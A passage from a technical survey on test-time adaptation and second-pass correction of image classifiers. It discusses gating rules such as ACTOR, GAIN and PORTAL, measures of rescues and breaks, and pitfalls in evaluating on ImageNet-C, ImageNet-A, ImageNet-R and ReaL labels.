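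TENT lowered accuracy in six of the 75 conditions: the three mildest changes in brightness and the mildest versions of fog, contrast and defocus blur. The other two methods also lost accuracy on the second-mildest fog. The original network was already at least 90% accurate on these images, so a method would have needed a rescue rate at least nine times its break rate to avoid losing accuracy. The losses were small, such as 1.1 points for TENT and 0.8 for BN-adapt on the mildest brightness change. Guha Majumdar and Saha didn't record changes to individual predictions, so nobody can separate these net figures into rescues and breaks.

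EATA differed from BN-adapt by only 0.09 points on average, which Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute to EATA's filter. The filter's threshold may explain most of this. Their version discards an image if its predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average of earlier predictions. When that average is spread evenly over ten classes, every possible prediction has a similarity of at least 0.32, so the filter would reject nearly every image. EATA's result would then reflect a badly chosen threshold and be weak evidence against selective adaptation in general.

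A user who doesn't know how badly the images are damaged could use Baek and colleagues' agreement line to estimate $e$ from unlabelled data, at least for artificial damage like this.

### Confidence as a gate

Most gates work image by image. The simplest one flags images with low confidence or high entropy, and it often works. In An and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on ImageNet fell when a multimodal model checked every image but rose when it checked only the uncertain ones.

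Under shift, a given confidence no longer corresponds to the same accuracy. For example, answers with 60% confidence might be right 60% of the time on photographs but only 30% on cartoons. The same threshold then flags groups with very different values of $e$, and it misses mistakes made with high confidence. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) measured calibration while TENT adapted a network to CIFAR-10-C, and found that calibration error grew with the severity of the corruption for both right and wrong predictions.

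*Not Every Correction Helps* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If predictions with the same list of probabilities are right more often after one run of test images than after another, no function of those probabilities alone can give the correct chance of being right in both cases. Confidence is still informative, but a gate also needs to account for the kind of images arriving.

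Another way to decide is to check whether the model's predictions are stable across altered copies of the image. In *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions of models like CLIP before and after adaptation. Adaptation often left predictions unchanged and sometimes made correct ones wrong. Their gate adapts the model only when its predictions for the altered copies are dissimilar. This saved computation by skipping nearly 85% of the adaptation without lowering overall accuracy, and in some cases accuracy rose. However, the gate doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes consistently across the copies.

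A doubtful first choice may still be more likely to be right than its replacement, so the gate also has to test the new evidence.

One such test is whether the replacement leads by some minimum amount, since most of Test-Time Correction's breaks were near-ties. However, Oh and colleagues compared those breaks with all the answers that ended up right, including the first choices the method kept, so rescues may also have small leads. If they do, a minimum lead would block them too. Among images with the right label in the top three, the method also broke fewer answers (3.3%) than it left wrong (14.6%).

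### Agreement and closeness together

Bang, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, combine low confidence with two tests of the new evidence. Their method, ACTOR, can be added to CLIP or to an existing test-time method. Unlike most of the methods above, it needs some labels from the new data, and a person provides them for up to a tenth of the test images. Once ACTOR has its first five labels, it handles each image as follows:

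1. If the entropy of the prediction is below 0.2, the first choice stands. With two labels, that is roughly a split of 95% to 5%.
2. Otherwise, ACTOR finds the two labelled images whose CLIP features are most similar to the new image's.
3. If those two images have the same label and their average similarity is above 0.85, that label becomes the answer.
4. If not, the first choice stands and ACTOR asks a person for the right label. This label comes too late to change the current answer, but it joins the memory for later images.

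Steps 2 and 3 amount to one score:

$$C(x) = \mathbb{1}[y_1 = y_2] \times \frac{\cos(x, x_1) + \cos(x, x_2)}{2}$$

where $x$ is the new image's features, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are those of the two labelled images, with labels $y_1$ and $y_2$. Some invented cases show how the two conditions work:

| Nearest labelled image | Second nearest | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin, 0.90 | violin, 0.84 | 0.87 | change to violin |
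| violin, 0.93 | cello, 0.91 | 0 | keep the first choice |
| violin, 0.86 | violin, 0.78 | 0.82 | keep the first choice |

When the label budget runs out, ACTOR adds a looser rule for uncertain images that fail the test, which accepts the nearest image's label if it is among the model's five highest-scoring labels. This is the only step that uses a candidate set. Before the budget runs out, ACTOR can choose any label in its memory.

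Bang and colleagues compared several ways of reusing the same labelled images. They started from TDA, an existing method that adjusts CLIP's scores using features from earlier test images, and averaged the results over five datasets, including ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Rule for changing the answer | Accuracy | Share of changes that were breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 65.31% | – |
| Use the nearest label | 67.00% | 14.98% |
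| Majority of the five nearest | 67.22% | 13.68% |
| Two nearest are close | 67.30% | 13.56% |
| Two nearest agree | 68.78% | 11.99% |
| Two nearest agree and are close | 69.50% | 5.28% |

Closeness alone was barely better than copying the nearest label. Agreement alone was more useful. Adding closeness to agreement more than halved the share of breaks but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, presumably because the stricter rule also prevented some rescues.

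The last column gives breaks as a share of all changes, while the break rate $b$ is a share of the first choices that were right. If a gate flags 1,000 images, 400 of them right at first, and the method makes 100 changes, 5 of them breaks, the column would show 5% (5/100), while $b$ would be 1.25% (5/400).

A stricter gate, which required three nearby labelled images instead of two, made ACTOR's corrections more accurate but lowered overall accuracy because ACTOR corrected fewer images. With the same number of labels, entropy worked better as an uncertainty measure than the highest probability on six of seven datasets, but worse on satellite images (79.6% versus 82.1%).

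### What the labels buy

ACTOR's gains vary widely between datasets. The table shows its results when added to TDA with ViT-B/16. The last column gives the calculated gain if the same number of labels were used only to replace the answers for a random tenth of the images.

| Test set | Labels per class, at most | TDA | TDA with ACTOR | Gain | Gain from replacing a random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
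| ImageNet | 5 | 70.08% | 70.88% | +0.80 | +3.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1 | 64.41% | 64.54% | +0.13 | +3.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5 | 50.96% | 55.01% | +4.05 | +4.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 15 | 80.52% | 80.83% | +0.31 | +1.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 4 | 60.13% | 60.73% | +0.60 | +4.0 |
| Flowers (102 species) | 2 | 71.62% | 82.28% | +10.66 | +2.8 |
| EuroSAT (10 kinds of land) | 81 | 63.95% | 79.61% | +15.66 | +3.6 |

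ImageNet-V2 has on average only one label per class, so two neighbours can seldom agree on the right class. ImageNet-R has more labels per class but gains little, perhaps because a painting and a cartoon of the same object look too different to count as close. The method does best on flowers and satellite images, where pictures of the same class resemble each other.

If the system could wait for the person's labels, using them directly would improve accuracy more than ACTOR does on ImageNet and all four of its variants. ACTOR makes most sense when predictions can't wait for a label, or when one label can correct many later images. It depends on labels that are accurate and reasonably prompt. Delaying labels by up to 1,000 images made little difference on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50,000 images, but lowered accuracy from about 46% to 42% on a set of 1,692 texture photographs.

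The gate adds some accuracy beyond what the labels alone provide. Bang and colleagues also started from plain CLIP and used the same labels to train the text that CLIP combines with each class name. Across 15 datasets, this gave about 65.2% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for ACTOR and 61.1% for CLIP alone.

### Why disagreement is not enough

A rule that overrules the first pass whenever the second disagrees always returns the second pass's answer, so it is exactly as accurate as the second pass alone. A large disagreement shows that at least one prediction is far from the truth, but not which one.

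The method in *Not Every Correction Helps*, called GAIN, therefore estimates whether a correction would improve on the original prediction. It needs no labels and never retrains the network. For each class, it keeps a running average of the features of earlier test images, starting from the network's own weights for that class. It compares a new image with these averages to get a proposed list of probabilities, $q$. It then repeats the calculation with an allowance for how uncertain each average is, which is greatest for classes with little evidence so far. This second list, $c$, serves as a check on the proposal. If $s$ is the original prediction, the estimated gain from replacing it is

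$$G = \sum_k c_k \ln \frac{q_k}{s_k}$$

$G$ is positive when the proposal fits the check better than the original prediction does. GAIN can also apply part of a correction, by blending the two predictions:

$$p_k \propto s_k^{\,1-\lambda}\, q_k^{\,\lambda}$$

A strength $\lambda$ of 0 keeps the original prediction and 1 replaces it completely. GAIN picks the value that brings the blend closest to $c$. Suppose the original prediction is cello 60% and violin 40%, and the proposal is cello 10% and violin 90%. The disagreement is the same in every row below, but the outcome depends on the check:

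| Check | Estimated gain | Strength | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| cello 20%, violin 80% | +0.29 | 0.69 | violin, 80% |
| cello 55%, violin 45% | −0.62 | 0.08 | cello, 55% |
| cello 70%, violin 30% | −1.01 | 0 | cello, 60% |

In the second row, a full replacement would be worse according to the check, but a slight adjustment still helps. The blend can match any check that lies between the two predictions when there are only two labels, but it usually can't when there are 1,000.

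Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones on ImageNet-C, using all fifteen types of damage in turn at the highest severity.

| How much of the correction to apply | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 5.4% |
| All of it | 58.6% | 11.2% |
| Half, for every image | 59.7% | 8.9% |
| Depends on the original prediction's entropy | 58.9% | 8.4% |
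| Depends on the size of the disagreement | 58.9% | 9.2% |
| Depends on the estimated gain | 61.9% | 6.0% |

Applying the proposed correction in full added 14.4 points, which is most of the improvement. The rules based on entropy and disagreement did worse than applying half the correction to every image. Using the estimated gain to choose a strength for each image did better than both rules, but it was only 0.9 points more accurate than the best fixed strength, which reached 61.0%. Its advantage in calibration was larger.

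The check can also miss errors because it uses the same class averages as the proposal. If earlier violin images have been added to the cello average, both lists of probabilities will favour cello. GAIN limits this problem by weighting each image's contribution to the averages by the probability that the original network gave to the final label. Without that weighting, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 59.9%.

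### Spending a few labels to choose a rule

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to choose between complete prediction rules, such as the unchanged network and the same network with new normalisation statistics. Its controller, PORTAL, makes one choice for each batch of images. PORTAL tests interventions in general and does not compare top-ranked classes or measure their agreement.

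PORTAL records every rule's predictions and sets aside part of the batch for labelling. It then requests labels for images where the rules disagree. One label tests all the rules at once. If one rule predicts "cello" and another "violin", the label "violin" counts in favour of the second, while "banjo" favours neither. It stops when the remaining labels couldn't change which rule is leading, or when the possible gain in accuracy is worth less than another label. The leading rule then labels the rest of the batch.

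The clearest case for such a choice comes from PACS, with a network trained only on photographs. The intervention recalculated the normalisation statistics from each batch and averaged the predictions for each image and its mirror image. This worked well when the styles arrived in blocks or mixed together. When the images arrived grouped by class, accuracy fell to 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unchanged network. A batch of only guitars has unusual averages, and correcting for them probably removes part of what identifies a guitar. PORTAL avoided this drop, but its accuracy of 51.28% was only 0.4 points above that of the unchanged network.

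In related experiments, the researchers applied an intervention only if it made fewer mistakes than the current model on a few labelled images. The figures are changes in accuracy relative to the current model. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections.

| Test set | Intervention on every batch | Intervention on selected batches |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | −5.80 | +2.26 |
| VLCS | −11.26 | −0.35 |
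| ImageNet-C | +1.41 | +0.59 |

The best policy differed by dataset. On PACS, it was best to select which batches to intervene on, and the gain was still 1.79 points after the researchers excluded the labelled images. On VLCS, selection prevented 97% of the accuracy loss from intervening on every batch, but never intervening would have prevented all of it. On ImageNet-C, intervening on every batch gained more than twice as much as selection. Selection is most useful when intervening can greatly raise or greatly lower accuracy, and it can lower accuracy when intervening nearly always helps.

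It is hard to choose between two rules with similar accuracy using only a few labels. In a comparison of two rules on images with altered brightness or JPEG compression, 75 labels still left a 24% to 39% chance of picking the worse one. Relying on old labels can also lead to the wrong choice. In a simulation where the better rule suddenly became the worse one, a controller that gave all past labels equal weight kept its old choice, and accuracy fell from 72% to 23%. Giving less weight to older labels brought accuracy back to 68%.

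The same idea could test a second pass over the top-ranked labels by comparing two rules, "keep the first choice" and "use the second pass". Only images on which the two rules differ can affect the result. Suppose the second pass changes 10% of answers, and half of the changes are rescues, 30% are breaks and the rest swap one wrong label for another. Labeling 50 of the changed images leaves about a 6% chance that rescues fail to outnumber breaks in the sample. If the 50 images are instead chosen at random from the full set, only about five will be changed ones, and the chance rises to about 40%.

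## How are these methods tested, and what can the scores show?

A benchmark supplies the correct label for every image, so researchers can count exactly how many wrong predictions a method corrects and how many correct predictions it makes wrong. Most papers report only accuracy, though, and a gain in accuracy can mean different things depending on the number of possible labels, how the benchmark's makers chose the images and what the method was allowed to use.

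### How many labels compete

CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so five candidates make up half of them. If a network gets an image wrong and ranks the other nine labels at random, the correct label will be among the next four 44% of the time. The table gives this chance for other label lists and candidate sets.

| Test set | Labels | 2 candidates | 3 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
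| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11.1% | 22.2% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A | 200 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A high top-5 hit rate on CIFAR-10 or PACS is therefore weak evidence that the network nearly recognised the object. The top-2 hit rate is more informative on these datasets.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cause a different problem because each has only 200 labels. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) limited ImageNet-R to 200 classes partly so that mistakes would be glaring. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, annotators would have had to tell drawings of Norwich terriers from drawings of Norfolk terriers. Researchers often restrict the classifier to the dataset's 200 labels. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) does this for ImageNet-A by dropping the other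 logits before softmax.

Restricting a benchmark to some of the classifier's labels changes the candidate set. Suppose a benchmark keeps violin, banjo and bow from the five-label classifier and drops cello and acoustic guitar. For the cartoon violin, the top two candidates change from cello and violin to violin and banjo. Violin's probability rises from 34.7% to 79.1%, so the first choice is correct without a second pass.

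A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs when choosing among 1,000 labels, but only 7.9% of those from ImageNet-R's 200 classes when choosing among just those 200 labels. Some of that difference comes from easier classes, and the rest comes from removing the similar-looking classes that a second pass is supposed to separate. A gain measured with 200 labels may therefore not carry over to 1,000. Confidence thresholds may not carry over either. Papers also need to report whether they restrict the labels before choosing the candidates, because a top-five list drawn from 1,000 labels might contain only one or two of the 200.

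### Averaging over kinds of damage

ImageNet-C is the best of these sets for following a single image, because it applies every type of corruption to the same 50,000 photographs. A researcher can see how severe the corruption must be before the correct label is no longer the top prediction, and how severe before it drops out of the candidate set.

The usual score for ImageNet-C hides all of this. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, because some kinds of damage are harder than others. They then average over the fifteen kinds to get the *mean corruption error* (mCE):

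$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the share of wrong first choices under damage $c$ at severity $s$. In this invented example with two kinds of damage, each error rate is an average over the five severities:

| Damage | AlexNet's errors | Network's errors | CE | Errors after second pass | CE after second pass |
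|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 40% | 20% | 50% | 22% | 55% |
| Noise | 80% | 60% | 75% | 57% | 71.3% |
| Mean | 60% | 40% | 62.5% | 39.5% | 63.1% |

The second pass raises average accuracy by half a point but worsens the mCE, which divides the error rate on each type of corruption by AlexNet's. AlexNet makes half as many errors under brightness changes as under noise, so each new error under brightness changes counts twice as much. A method that corrects predictions on heavily corrupted images but introduces errors on lightly corrupted ones can easily raise average accuracy while worsening the mCE.

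Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images to measure how much accuracy falls when images are damaged. A second pass that lowered accuracy on clean images without changing it on damaged ones would reduce that fall and so improve the relative mCE.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when they have the same name. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines to produce the damaged images. The set also has four extra kinds of damage, and some papers, such as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), count all 19.

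A companion set, ImageNet-P, comes closer to testing the candidates themselves. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames that change very slightly, for example by tilting. One of the scores measures how much the top-five list changes between frames. This distance is 2 if the first and second labels trade places, and 1 if the fifth label drops to sixth. As with other stability measures, a list that is wrong in the same way in every frame gets a perfect score.

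### Photographs chosen because a network failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from photographs found on iNaturalist, Flickr and a search engine. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph and deleted it if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then shortlisted at most 15 examples of each confusion between two classes and picked clear pictures from the shortlist by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the network filter, 1,452 were shortlisted and 80 were included in the final set.

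For those two networks, every first choice on ImageNet-A is wrong, so even a rule that swaps each first choice for a random candidate can raise accuracy but not lower it. Similar networks are in nearly the same position. DenseNet-121 gets about 2% right, so a second pass improves accuracy if its rescue rate is more than 1/49 of its break rate. A gain on such a network may only show that the rule readily abandons first choices.

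The selection also puts some methods at a disadvantage. A vote among those ten crops would score zero with the original networks, because the filter removed every photograph that they could classify correctly from even one crop. The 15% limit may also have favored photographs whose right label is far down the list.

Both effects are weaker for networks that are less like a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. CLIP with ViT-B/16 classifies about half of ImageNet-A correctly when it chooses among 200 labels, so a correction method can change some of its correct predictions to wrong ones. Crops of the same photographs can still improve its accuracy.

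### Clean images and hidden breaks

A second pass can do the most damage on clean photographs, because the network already gets most of them right. The ordinary ResNet-50 is right on 92.1% of the clean photographs from ImageNet-R's 200 classes and on 36.1% of ImageNet-R itself. If a second pass corrected 10% of the wrong answers in each set and made 2% of the right ones wrong, accuracy would rise by 5.7 points on ImageNet-R and fall by 1.1 points on the clean photographs. Testing only on ImageNet-R would not reveal that loss.

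The clean set should have the same label list as the shifted one. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the shift with the effect of the extra labels. Both accuracies should also appear separately, because the gap between them can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues measured it for several ways of training ResNet-50:

| Training | Errors on clean photographs | Errors on ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
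| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| Photographs repainted in artistic styles | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| Two kinds of altered images, DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| Adversarial images | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |

Adversarial training has the smallest gap and the most errors on both sets.

### Pictures with more than one right label

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several things. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues asked people to label every object in 10,000 validation images. More than a fifth of the images contained objects from at least two classes. In nearly a third of those, most people thought the main object was not the one ImageNet had labeled.

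They also looked at images where the right label was in a network's top five but not first. In about 20% of these images, the more recent networks' first choice was a different object that was also in the picture. EfficientNet-B7, one of the networks they tested, has 84.6% top-1 and 97.0% top-5 accuracy. If the 20% holds for it, a second pass could gain about 2.5 of the 12.4 points between the two just by switching from one object in the picture to another. Most of the gap must have other causes, including real confusion about a single object.

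In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set. They used six networks to generate candidate labels, and five people judged the candidates for each of the 24,889 images where the networks didn't all agree with the original label. The resulting "Reassessed Labels", or ReaL, contain 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images, which ended up with no label. About 29% of the relabelled images show several objects or have labels that mean the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

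ReaL counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of the image's labels. Scoring ResNet-50 this way raises its accuracy from 76.1% to 82.9%. ImageNet's own labels score 90.0%, and some networks already score higher.

Suppose a photograph shows a cello and a violin and ImageNet labels it "cello". A change of answer can then count differently under the two sets of labels:

| First choice | After second pass | With ImageNet's label | With both labels |
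|---|---|---|---|
| violin | cello | rescue | no change |
| cello | violin | break | no change |
| banjo | violin | no change | rescue |
| violin | banjo | no change | break |

Swaps like the first two inflate the counts, and they also change the net gain if they are more common in one direction than the other. They may be, because networks can learn which of several valid labels ImageNet tends to use. Photographs in the class "desktop computer", for example, usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking one of the valid labels at random would match ImageNet's choice 29.9% of the time, but two of the strongest networks that Beyer and colleagues tested matched it 71.1% of the time. A second pass trained on ImageNet's labels could learn the same pattern and be credited with rescues without recognising objects any better.

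ReaL is also missing some correct labels. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues had five experts review 676 apparent mistakes by a very large network, identified using a different set of multiple labels. About 44% were right answers, unclear cases or faults in the original labels. For 221 of the images, the network had given an answer that none of the networks used to build those labels had given, and the panel judged it correct in 140 cases. A second pass that finds a new right answer can therefore still have it counted as a break. Reviewing a few hundred changed answers by hand would be a practical check.

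ImageNet-C uses the same photographs as ImageNet, so predictions on it can be scored directly with the ReaL labels. Pictures showing several classes were removed by hand from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, so images with more than one correct label should be less of a problem there.

### One method, two very different scores

One method's published scores can differ more between papers than competing methods' scores differ within a paper. Both Oh and colleagues and Huang and colleagues list results for CLIP with ViT-B/16 on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. The ZERO method takes a vote among confident crops, while the other methods reuse information from earlier test images.

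| Method | Oh and colleagues' table | Huang and colleagues' table |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 47.0% | 42.0% |
| OGA | 64.5% | 53.9% |
| TDA | 58.0% | 54.1% |
| BCA | 56.6% | 35.5% |
| DPE | 55.8% | 37.1% |
| ZERO | 34.3% | 37.2% |

BCA scores 9.6 points above CLIP in one table and 6.5 points below it in the other. Many of the figures in the first table probably come from the original papers, which used their own label wordings and settings, while Huang and colleagues ran everything in the second table in one codebase. Several choices in the test protocol can cause differences like these.

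Batch size matters for methods that adapt to groups of images. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) found that TENT's results on CIFAR-10-C changed a lot between batches of 1 and 16, and much less from 16 to 128. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) gives its main results for batches of 200 on the corrupted CIFAR sets and 64 on ImageNet-C, so they don't show how well its method works on a single image. Some methods hardly depend on batch size. The method in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) scored 43.5% on ImageNet-R one image at a time and 43.6% in batches of 64, compared with 41.8% for the unadapted network.

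Another choice is whether the method resets between inputs or carries its changes forward. Prompt tuning for CLIP normally resets after every image. When Huang and colleagues removed the reset, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%, because each update built on earlier mistakes.

The order of arrival matters for the same reason. Test-Time Correction did about equally well in different random orders, but that doesn't show how it would do if all the images of one class came first. PORTAL's experiments on PACS showed that grouping images by class can badly hurt an intervention. Grouping can also help. When Huang and colleagues sent one class at a time, most methods stayed close to plain CLIP, but MOON, which labels each batch jointly and estimates which classes are common in it, reached 71.0%.

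Test-Time Correction fills its memory with its own predictions in some of Oh and colleagues' tests and with labelled training pictures in others. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), like ACTOR, requests a limited number of labels during the test. Results that use labels in either of these ways shouldn't be ranked with those from methods that use none.

Choosing a method's settings by their test accuracy is a less visible way to use test labels. In Huang and colleagues' study, changing only the learning rate moved the accuracy of two CLIP methods by 5.3 and 7.1 points. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) found that the ranking of methods could change depending on whether settings were chosen with or without the test labels. One method's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 61.3% when the test labels were used to choose its settings, and ranged from 59.3% to 61.1% under different label-free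 selection rules. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends tuning on ImageNet-C's extra kinds of image damage and then keeping those settings for every other test set. It also warns that properly tuned simple baselines can match sophisticated methods.

### When answers can arrive too late

Standard tests wait for each method to finish adapting before sending more images. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, instead sent images at a constant speed, so slower methods could adapt to fewer of them. In this test, SHOT, a method from 2020, beat SAR, a leading method from 2023.

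Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, also tested deadlines measured in milliseconds. If batches that the system misses count as wrong, the score is

$$U = \alpha \times \text{accuracy on the batches served}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of batches the system handles in time. A method that manages only half of them must double the original accuracy to break even. Across 240 tests on ImageNet-C with various time limits, the method that won most often without a limit lost 211.

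A gate reduces the added time by running the second pass on only some images. If a second pass takes as long as four first passes but runs on only 20% of images, the average time per image is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 first passes. A system that can only just keep up with a camera feed using the classifier alone would still miss about 44% of the images. With reordering, the first choice is ready before the second pass starts, so the system could return it whenever time runs out and lose only the correction.

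### Rankings by type of shift

Which method scores highest depends on the test set, even when every method is tested under the same protocol. In a June 2026 study, Huang and colleagues averaged each method's accuracy over three groups of data: four variants of ImageNet, ten specialised datasets on subjects such as flowers and aircraft, and ImageNet-C.

| Method | Main idea | ImageNet variants | Specialised sets | ImageNet-C |
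|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | – | 57.20% | 63.76% | 25.51% |
| TPS | Shift each label's text vector | 63.01% | 65.17% | 27.43% |
| ZERO | Vote among confident crops | 60.93% | 64.11% | 22.95% |
| OnZeta | Estimate class frequencies from earlier images | 59.86% | 69.39% | 29.38% |
| DeYO | Adjust the network's normalisation | 57.86% | 64.33% | 34.98% |
| BCA | Update class information from earlier images | 57.56% | 63.18% | 3.93% |

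TPS, OnZeta and DeYO each score highest in one of the three columns. Averaging the columns would hide these differences, because the three methods' averages are within about a point of each other. ZERO gains 3.7 points on the ImageNet variants but falls below plain CLIP on damaged images. BCA doesn't appear to hurt performance on the variants, but its score collapses on ImageNet-C.

DeYO's lead on damaged images fits the earlier results for normalisation. Huang and colleagues suggest that specialised sets contain classes that a method learns best by collecting examples over time. The study shows that a method's result on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch predicts little about its result on ImageNet-C. It doesn't include Test-Time Correction, so it can't show how a method that checks a few candidate classes would rank.

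### Breaks have an older name

Researchers who study software updates have counted breaks for years. When a new model replaces an old one, a *negative flip* is an image that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{number of negative flips}}{\text{number of images}}$$

The negative flip rate also applies to a second pass if the first choice counts as the old model's answer and the final answer as the new model's. It divides the number of breaks by the number of images, whereas the break rate $b$ divides it by the number of correct first choices. Closed-Loop Inference with ResNet-18 made 1,269 breaks on 50,000 images, a negative flip rate of 2.5% and a break rate of 3.6%.

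This research also offers ways to limit breaks. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* changes a stored label only if

$$\frac{P(\text{new label is right})}{P(\text{old label is right})} > \frac{\text{cost of a break}}{\text{value of a rescue}}$$

If violin has a 60% chance of being right and cello 20%, violin is three times as likely to be right. The rule then changes "cello" to "violin" if a break is weighted twice as heavily as a rescue, but not if it is weighted ten times as heavily. The probabilities come from how often each model confuses each class on labelled data, and those rates may not hold under shift.

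Another option is to fix the largest acceptable negative flip rate in advance and look for the largest gain that stays within that limit. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies such a limit to a system that can withhold its answer but not replace it, and sets the threshold on held-out images. A gate for reordering could use the same procedure.

### What a useful report contains

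A paper on a second pass needs to give at least:

- the number of rescues and breaks
- accuracy on clean images with the same labels
- separate results for each type of shift, and for each severity where there are several
- a confidence-only baseline, which runs the same second pass on the least confident images, as many as the gate flags
- a random baseline, which picks one of the candidates at random for each flagged image
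- the best possible reordering, which picks the right label whenever it is a candidate
- the added time and memory per image, and any labels used

In an invented example, a model classifies 1,000 shifted images. It ranks the right label first for 600, second or third for 200, and lower for 200. The gate flags 300 images. The right label is first for 100 of these and second or third for 120.

| Rule | Rescues | Breaks | Right afterwards |
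|---|---|---|---|
| No second pass | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Random candidate for flagged images | 40 | 67 | 573 |
| Second pass on the 300 least confident images | 50 | 30 | 620 |
| Second pass on flagged images | 60 | 20 | 640 |
| Best possible reordering of flagged images | 120 | 0 | 720 |
| Best possible reordering of all images | 200 | 0 | 800 |

Using the new evidence gets 67 more images right than choosing at random, and using the gate gets 20 more right than using plain confidence. The method achieves a third of the possible gain on the images it flagged. On ImageNet-A, with the networks used to filter it, even the random rule could only raise accuracy, so a gain there would be weak evidence that the method works.

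The numbers of rescues and breaks also determine how certain the net gain is. A rough 95% margin, in images, is $2\sqrt{\text{rescues} + \text{breaks}}$. For 60 rescues and 20 breaks, the gain is 40 ± 18 images. For 190 rescues and 150 breaks, the gain is still 40, but the margin is 37, so the true gain could be close to zero.

Each method should also be compared with a larger network, or with a vote over altered copies of the input, using the same amount of computation. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* suggests testing on the most robust network available for the task, because a gain on a weak network matters little to someone who can replace it.
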